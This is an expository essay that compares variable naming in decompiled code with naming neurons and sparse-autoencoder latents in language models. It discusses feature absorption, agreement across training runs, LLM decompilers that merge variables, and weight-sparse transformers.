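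To look for compounds in a real model, GPT-2 Small, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE), called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE reconstructed each latent's direction from a set of 2,304 directions, using about four at a time. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the latent's label out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

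The pieces also resembled the latents of an ordinary small autoencoder. Leask and colleagues conclude that large autoencoders build many of their latents out of simpler ones. But their decomposition accounts for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and a network could have a genuine feature for Einstein whose direction lies close to those for Germany and science. The experiment shows that we can describe the Einstein latent as a compound, but not that the network uses it as one.

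### General features with holes in them

Feature absorption is a less visible fault. It can happen when a specific feature, such as the word "lion", always implies a general one, such as "starts with the letter L". If the "lion" latent's direction also includes the letter feature, that latent can reconstruct the word by itself, and the general latent doesn't fire on "lion" even though the word starts with L.

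Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions and are both on at strength 1. Separate latents need a total strength of 2, while the tilted "lion" latent needs 1.41. Unlike the compound AB, tilting requires no extra latent. It also doesn't reduce accuracy, because "lion" always appears with its first letter, so no input requires the original "lion" direction.

When a latent for "lion" absorbs the feature for an initial L, the labels of both latents become misleading. The general latent still looks like a detector for words that start with L because its strongest examples all fit, but those examples don't show that it fails to fire on "lion". The label "lion" leaves out that the latent also represents the initial L. Anyone who used the general latent to detect an initial L would miss the words that have their own latents. *A is for Absorption* found higher rates of absorption in Gemma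 Scope autoencoders that were wider and had fewer active latents.

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders are designed to prevent this by changing the training objective. The researcher divides the latents into nested groups, for example the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Each group has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents, and training minimises the groups' combined error. General features tend to end up in the smallest group, where one latent has to serve many inputs.

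Suppose the smallest group contains the L latent but not the "lion" latent. On the word "lion", that group's squared error is 2 if the L latent is inactive. If the L latent fires, the squared error is 1, plus a penalty of 0.1. Keeping it inactive would raise the group's loss by 0.9 and lower the full autoencoder's loss by only about 0.06, so training keeps the general latent active. The method protects general features from specific ones, but the researcher must still choose how many groups to use and how large to make them, and these sizes influence what counts as general.

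### Whether two runs agree

If a network had one correct list of features and autoencoders found it, two training runs should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with pairs of top-k autoencoders. The two autoencoders in each pair were trained on the same model and the same text in the same order, and differed only in their random initial weights.

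Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers used a standard matching algorithm to pair each latent with one in the other autoencoder. They counted a pair as shared only if matching on the encoder weights and matching on the decoder weights both produced it, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two runs shared 42% of their latents for autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

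With nine runs on the small model, about 35% of one run's latents had no counterpart in any other. Some of these were interpretable. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The closest match in another run was a latent for characters inside longer words, with a similarity of only 0.10.

The size of the disagreement depends on the method. Autoencoders trained with the older penalty on total strength agreed more than top-k ones, and earlier work on GPT-2 found over 90% agreement using smaller autoencoders of that older type. Longer training increased agreement, while adding latents or letting more of them be active at once reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder offers a useful way to divide up activations rather than a universal list of what the model uses.

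This result leaves two explanations open. A correct list may not exist, or it may exist and training may stop short of it, since the autoencoder's loss has many points where small changes to the weights bring no improvement. Similarly, the fact that two compilers assign registers differently does not mean the program had no variables.

We can't choose the right split just by checking which one gives pieces that people can understand. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show why in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder and then tried to recognise which tokens would activate them.

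In many settings, labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in larger models. Scores fell close to chance in a control where each word got a new random representation every time it appeared. Random networks apparently preserve enough of the structure of ordinary text for an autoencoder to find regular patterns in it.

The latents in the random networks mostly fired on one token or a few, while those in the trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers held more abstract features. Heap and colleagues argue that a good average label score cannot show that the latents came from what the network learned, and they recommend routinely running the same tests on a randomised copy. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

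### The case for a definite list

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of a definite list. They assume that a model's representation of any text is exactly a sum of at most K directions, which they call atoms, drawn from a much longer list of M. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other list can describe every representation with fewer than K directions at a time, and any list shorter than M must sometimes use at least 2K.

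They explain the idea with an invented word, "sidewalktree", which would save effort for someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. But to describe a tree in a field, that person would need a second word to cancel the sidewalk, and would be better off with "sidewalk" and "tree".

The conditions matter because they exclude the awkward cases. One condition is that feature strengths vary freely, so that "blue" and "square" don't always come on in the same proportion. Without it, the nine combined latents would be a perfectly good list. Another condition is that no small set of directions comes close to cancelling out. The triangle fails this condition if two features can be on together, since its three directions sum to zero. Any list that contains A, B and their compound also fails it, and training an ordinary autoencoder does not prevent such a list.

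The theory makes predictions that experiments can check. According to a second theorem, an autoencoder too small for the full list of atoms should still find the most common ones if it has a suitable number of active latents. Larger autoencoders should keep these atoms and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers.

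| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Latents in a small autoencoder reappear in every larger one | About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes |
| Autoencoders trained on different texts find many of the same latents | 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method |
| Large autoencoders find both general and specific features | For letter prefixes, places and species, average recovery at every level was best at the two largest sizes |

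The third prediction goes against the usual account of feature splitting, in which specific features permanently replace general ones. For example, the latent that best detected the initial letter "a" became less accurate as the autoencoder grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. When the researchers gave the smaller autoencoders as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with the higher rates that *A is for Absorption* found in sparser autoencoders.

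They also found that some latents in small autoencoders were mixtures of latents from larger ones. In an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, one latent fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, and questions about the Transformers toys and films. In the largest autoencoder, which had 131,072 latents, the toys and the electrical devices had separate latents.

Leask and colleagues explained latents from large autoencoders as sums of latents from small ones, and Peng and colleagues did the reverse. Both explanations can be right because they describe different kinds of mixture. The Einstein latent combines properties that all hold at once, so it is a candidate for over-splitting. The "transform" latent fires on any one of several unrelated things, so it is under-split, much like a polysemantic neuron. Enlarging an autoencoder can correct under-splitting while introducing over-splitting.

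The evidence for atoms is still incomplete. A match at 0.7 allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart, which is far closer than chance in a space of several thousand dimensions but not close to identical. Between 41% and 74% of the latents had no match when the training texts differed. Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest autoencoder as stand-ins for atoms but have no way to check this. Their experiments also used embedding models, whereas the doubts about uniqueness come from work on layers inside language models. The results strongly support the claim that common features are more stable than Paulo and Belrose's totals suggest, but they are weaker evidence that a complete list exists.

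### When to stop

For a register or stack slot, the analyst can begin with the phi-function groups and name each one based on its own uses. Two groups should become one variable only if the same name suits both, their types agree and their live ranges never overlap. If any of these conditions is in doubt, two similar names such as `index1` and `index2` do less harm than one wrong name.

The analyst does not have to reproduce the programmer's list of variables exactly. The source of the n-choose-r program had three variables, but two are enough. The phi-functions join `n` and `num`, and the name `factor` suits both because `n` is the first factor. The answer in `edx3` needs its own name.

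The original source still determines whether two live ranges were one variable, so the analyst's guess is either right or wrong. The analyst can check it if the source turns up or someone finds a copy of the program with debug information.

A researcher who splits a network has no such record and must decide what the pieces are for. Leask and colleagues advise trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. A researcher needs the general latent to detect base64 text, but a narrower one to study how a model reads encoded digits. A nested autoencoder may supply both.

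When a general latent breaks up, the results of Peng and colleagues suggest trying more active latents before adding latents to the dictionary. Even if the general latent survives, the researcher should check which latents fire on inputs where it ought to fire but doesn't, since this is the most direct way to notice absorption.

Latents that reappear at several sizes and in several training runs are the best candidates for lasting names. The others can still be useful, as the Supreme Court latent shows, but their names apply to a single run. If splitting further yields latents no more informative than those from a randomised copy of the network, a higher label score doesn't justify keeping the split.

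One feature may also appear in several places, as `r` did. Sharkey and colleagues mention research suggesting that some representations in language models span several layers, so autoencoders trained on each layer separately could find the same feature repeatedly. A label should therefore come with the layer, the size of the autoencoder, the number of active latents and the training run. Hex-Rays similarly prints a variable's register beside its declaration, so the analyst can see when two differently named variables came from the same register.

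## When a location can be named without splitting it

Splitting takes time, and in a network it also requires an autoencoder that reproduces the activations only approximately. Analysts and researchers therefore often name a location without splitting it. The risk depends on how likely the location is to be shared and on whether later evidence would expose a wrong name.

### Locations that hold one variable

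In unoptimised code, where each source variable usually keeps its own stack slot, a loop step such as `i = i + 1` becomes three instructions:

```
mov eax, [rbp-4]     load i from its slot
add eax, 1           add one
mov [rbp-4], eax     store it back
```

Even in an unoptimised program, only stack slots such as `[rbp-4]` can safely keep one name throughout a function. The register `eax` can't, because it carries almost every value on its way to or from memory.

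In optimised code, an analyst can attach a name to a location over a range of addresses. In `send_block`, `r2` would be named `len` on lines 1 to 4, `i` on lines 5 to 9 and `err` on lines 10 to 12. This avoids declaring new variables, but the analyst still has to find where each live range begins and ends. A variable may also need several ranges, as `func` would in the Windows directory example, because `h` briefly occupies `eax`.

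### Provisional names

Analysts rarely try to recover a whole program. A binary can be hundreds of megabytes, and they usually want one thing from it, such as a vulnerability or the function that reads a certain file format. Beginners tend to follow every value from register to register, while experts guess what a stretch of code does and look at the details only where the guess matters. For example, image decompression often uses a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is rare in most other code. If the code that handles image files calls a block full of these instructions, that block is probably the decompressor, and an analyst can name it before reading it closely.

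A provisional variable name works the same way. Suppose a decompiler prints one variable for `r2`, and the analyst calls it `len` after reading as far as line 4. The loop doesn't fit this name, because the value starts at 0 and goes up by one, so the analyst splits the variable at line 5 and calls the new one `i`. If the new variable runs to the end of the function, as it does with the Hex-Rays command for stack slots, the last lines become:

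```
i = transmit(buf);
log_result(i);
return finish(buf, i);
```

Before the first split, `len = transmit(buf)` seemed to confirm the name `len`. After it, a loop counter receives the result of a transmission, which looks odd, so the analyst will probably split again. The loop therefore exposes both mistakes. If `send_block` had no loop, `r2` would hold the length and then the error code, and nothing would look wrong.

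Experts can work this quickly because their tools have already analysed the program, which can take hours for a large binary. That analysis splits most of the variables that later receive provisional names, so provisional naming is weak evidence against splitting before naming.

With language models, provisional names now take almost no effort to produce. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 24 novices and 24 experts each solve two reverse-engineering puzzles, one with a language model's help and one without. Among other things, the model could summarise functions and rename all their variables. With its help, novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98%, to the level of the experts, who gained little.

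Participants also recovered at least 66% more names, types and comments with the model, but most of these were unhelpful and added noise. An analyst still has to read and judge a name that took no effort to produce. The study covered only two puzzles, and the participants could read the code but not run it.

### Decompilers that write the names themselves

Some language models write decompiled code with the names already in it. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 such systems. Twelve can start from the output of an ordinary decompiler, which has already grouped the reads and writes into variables. The model may then keep, merge or split those variables. The other six start from machine code or a similar low-level form, so the model has to do the grouping itself. In either case, the resulting C code doesn't normally show which register each variable came from.

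*SK2Decompile* (2025) describes a system that recovers a program's structure first and its names second. This is close to the rule of separating before naming, but the first step can still merge variables. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) describes how the system's training scores that step. Output scores 0 if it doesn't compile; otherwise it scores 1 plus the overlap between its placeholder names and the expected ones, as a fraction from 0 to 1. If the expected code has eight placeholders and the model merges two of them, leaving seven, the score drops only from 2 to about 1.88.

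Liu and colleagues give an example of such a merge in a function called `decode6`, which converts a position number into x and y coordinates on a grid. The grid's columns are six units wide, except the last, which takes the remaining width. On a grid 16 wide and 8 high, the first two columns hold 48 positions each, so position 100 is number 4 in the last column, which starts at x = 12 and is 4 wide.

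The source uses the fixed number 6 for a full column and a variable `D` for the width of the current column, which is 4 here. SK2Decompile's version uses one variable for both.

| Step | Original | SK2Decompile |
|---|---|---|
| Width used for the earlier columns | 6 | 4 |
| Start of the last column | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Positions left after the earlier columns | 100 − 2 × 48 = 4 | 100 − 2 × 32 = 36 |
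| Result (x, y) | (12, 6) | (8, −2) |

The benchmark's ten tests never reached the last column, so the faulty version passed them all. It matched the original on 70 of the 100 inputs that Liu and colleagues generated. The unedited output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched the original on all 100.

Merging the variables in `r2` did not change the result of `send_block`, because it never needs two of them at once. But `decode6` needs both widths in the same calculation, so merging them changes the result. A language model can therefore make a merge that no correct compiler would make.

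Liu and colleagues tested eight systems by running the original and decompiled functions on the same inputs and comparing the results. On four established test collections, LLM4Decompile, which rewrites Ghidra's output, produced code that behaved differently from the original for 13% to 21% of functions, compared with 1% to 4% for Ghidra alone. On functions from real projects, the strongest model that rewrote Ghidra's output raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the rate at which the code matched the original fell from 74% to 62%.

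They trace the differences mainly to fields, types, function calls and conditions that the models invented, so merges like the one in `decode6` are probably a minority of the errors. All these errors are hard to notice because a language model fills the gaps in what it could work out with plausible code, while an ordinary decompiler marks them with placeholders such as `undefined4`.

*FidelityGPT* (2025) uses a language model to correct over-splitting. It reports that register reuse often leads decompilers to print redundant variables, and it prompts the model to find them. Long functions are given to the model in pieces, so a variable may look redundant because its uses are in another piece. An analyst who deleted or merged such a variable based on the model's output could introduce an error.

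Recompiling the code can catch some of these mistakes. *Echo* (2026) describes a system that looks for source code that compiles back to the original instructions. Tests on the Mirai malware found both harmless mismatches, such as the compiler choosing a different register for the same value, and real errors, such as a value reaching the wrong later calculation. Comparing the instructions this way would expose the merge in `decode6`, but not the misleading name `len` in `send_block`.

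The ordinary decompiler still matters when a language model edits its output. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) measured how often whole programs reproduced at least some of their original output after a language model had repaired the decompiled code. With the same model, the rate was 1.1% for RetDec and 22.3% for IDA, which includes the Hex-Rays decompiler. When different models repaired IDA's output, the rate ranged only from 13.9% to 22.3%. The benchmark didn't measure whether names were right, but its results support doing the underlying analysis well before a model rewrites the code.

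### Several descriptions for one neuron

One way to name a neuron without splitting it is to give it several labels, as *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* does with five. The labels scored worse for the newer Llama 3.1 8B and for autoencoder latents than for GPT-2 XL. A score of 0.5 in the table is no better than guessing.

| What received the labels | Best of five labels | Average of the five |
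|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Latents for GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Latents for Gemma 2 (Gemma Scope) | 0.54 | 0.43 |

For Llama, the best label scored only a little higher than the 0.65 that borrowed labels reached on GPT-2 XL, and the average label was almost useless.

The researchers take the lower scores for latents as further evidence that splitting may not make a network easier to interpret. However, their formula gives no credit for ties, and a tie occurs when a latent is inactive on both a fitting sentence and an ordinary one. Latents are inactive most of the time, so ties may partly explain the gap and the average below 0.5. The five labels for a Gemma Scope latent were also more alike than those for a neuron, as we would expect if splitting had removed some of the mixture.

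A reader who sees several labels on a neuron can tell that it is shared, but not which meaning applies to a particular activation. The labels are like a note that `r2` holds "a length, a position or an error code" without the line numbers where it holds each one, so they are most useful as a guide to which meanings a later split should separate.

### Naming neurons for one task

A researcher can instead name a neuron only for the task under study. Arora and colleagues did this with 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, Llama 3.1 8B has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's most likely next words and kept the neurons whose estimated contribution was above a threshold.

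For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then changed the activations of one group at a time, and for five of the six groups the model's top answer changed as expected. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. For most of the 50 questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

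These neurons may respond to unrelated things in other text, but that doesn't matter for this question, just as "position" is the right name for `r2` on line 7 whatever the register holds elsewhere. However, the names apply only to the task, and the labels came from general text. One neuron in the "Dallas" group was labeled as responding primarily to Houston.

*ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, tries to describe neurons by their role in the task. It groups them automatically, then has a language model summarise which parts of the input drive each group and how the group affects the output.

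This method needs no autoencoder and leaves no reconstruction error, and Arora and colleagues recommend trying the neurons thoroughly before replacing them. But only 23 of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit are labelled, and the researchers chose those partly for their clear labels. They acknowledge that such circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Training networks to share less

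Neurons also need less splitting if training leaves them with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

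They compared these models with ordinary ones on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and a later part of the network copies its value to the end of the string.

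Only some of the neurons and other parts in these circuits kept the same meaning on general code. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also did other work. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and for a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made predictions worse. Leo Gao writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method ensures that the network has no interference weights, but "at a terrible cost".

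The small circuits also may not show how the full models work. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't match the models' real computations. Gao and colleagues themselves write that holding the other parts at their averages is an imperfect test.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later examined single weights instead of neurons. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they removed one weight at a time and noted where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for those places, such as "the word is `import` or `from`". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and checked on new text whether this undid most of the damage.

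About 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had a rule that held up, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The rules cover only simple patterns in nearby text, so the true share may be higher. The share also depended heavily on which language model wrote the rules, but it was always higher for the sparse models.

One neuron in the sparse model seemed easy to label because it fired mainly on numbers. Some of its nine incoming weights mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones. The label "numbers" is correct, and a researcher who needs more detail can name the weights without first splitting the neuron into latents.

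### Splitting first or naming first

Splitting a location before naming it prevents mistakes that further evidence may not expose. More lines like `len = transmit(buf)`, more tests like the ten for `decode6`, or a few more of a shared neuron's strongest examples would only make people more confident in the mistake.

Naming a location first takes less work than splitting it first, and can show where a split is needed. A name implies how the value should behave, so the first place where the value behaves differently is a good place to look for a boundary, as with the loop in `send_block`. Naming can also narrow the work. Arora and colleagues reduced a large model to 257 neurons for one question, and checking those neurons for sharing takes much less work than splitting every layer.

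Whether to name a location before splitting it therefore depends on how difficult splitting is. Splitting a register is automatic and exact, so there is little reason to name it first. Splitting an aliased stack slot takes manual work, so a provisional name is reasonable until the analyst knows where the slot's purpose changes. Splitting a neuron is the most difficult and can lose information, so the case for naming it first is stronger.

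If a neuron's name is accurate only in a certain context, the name should include that context, for example "Texas, in questions about state capitals". Anyone who wants to use that neuron to detect mentions of Texas in other text should first check what else activates it there.
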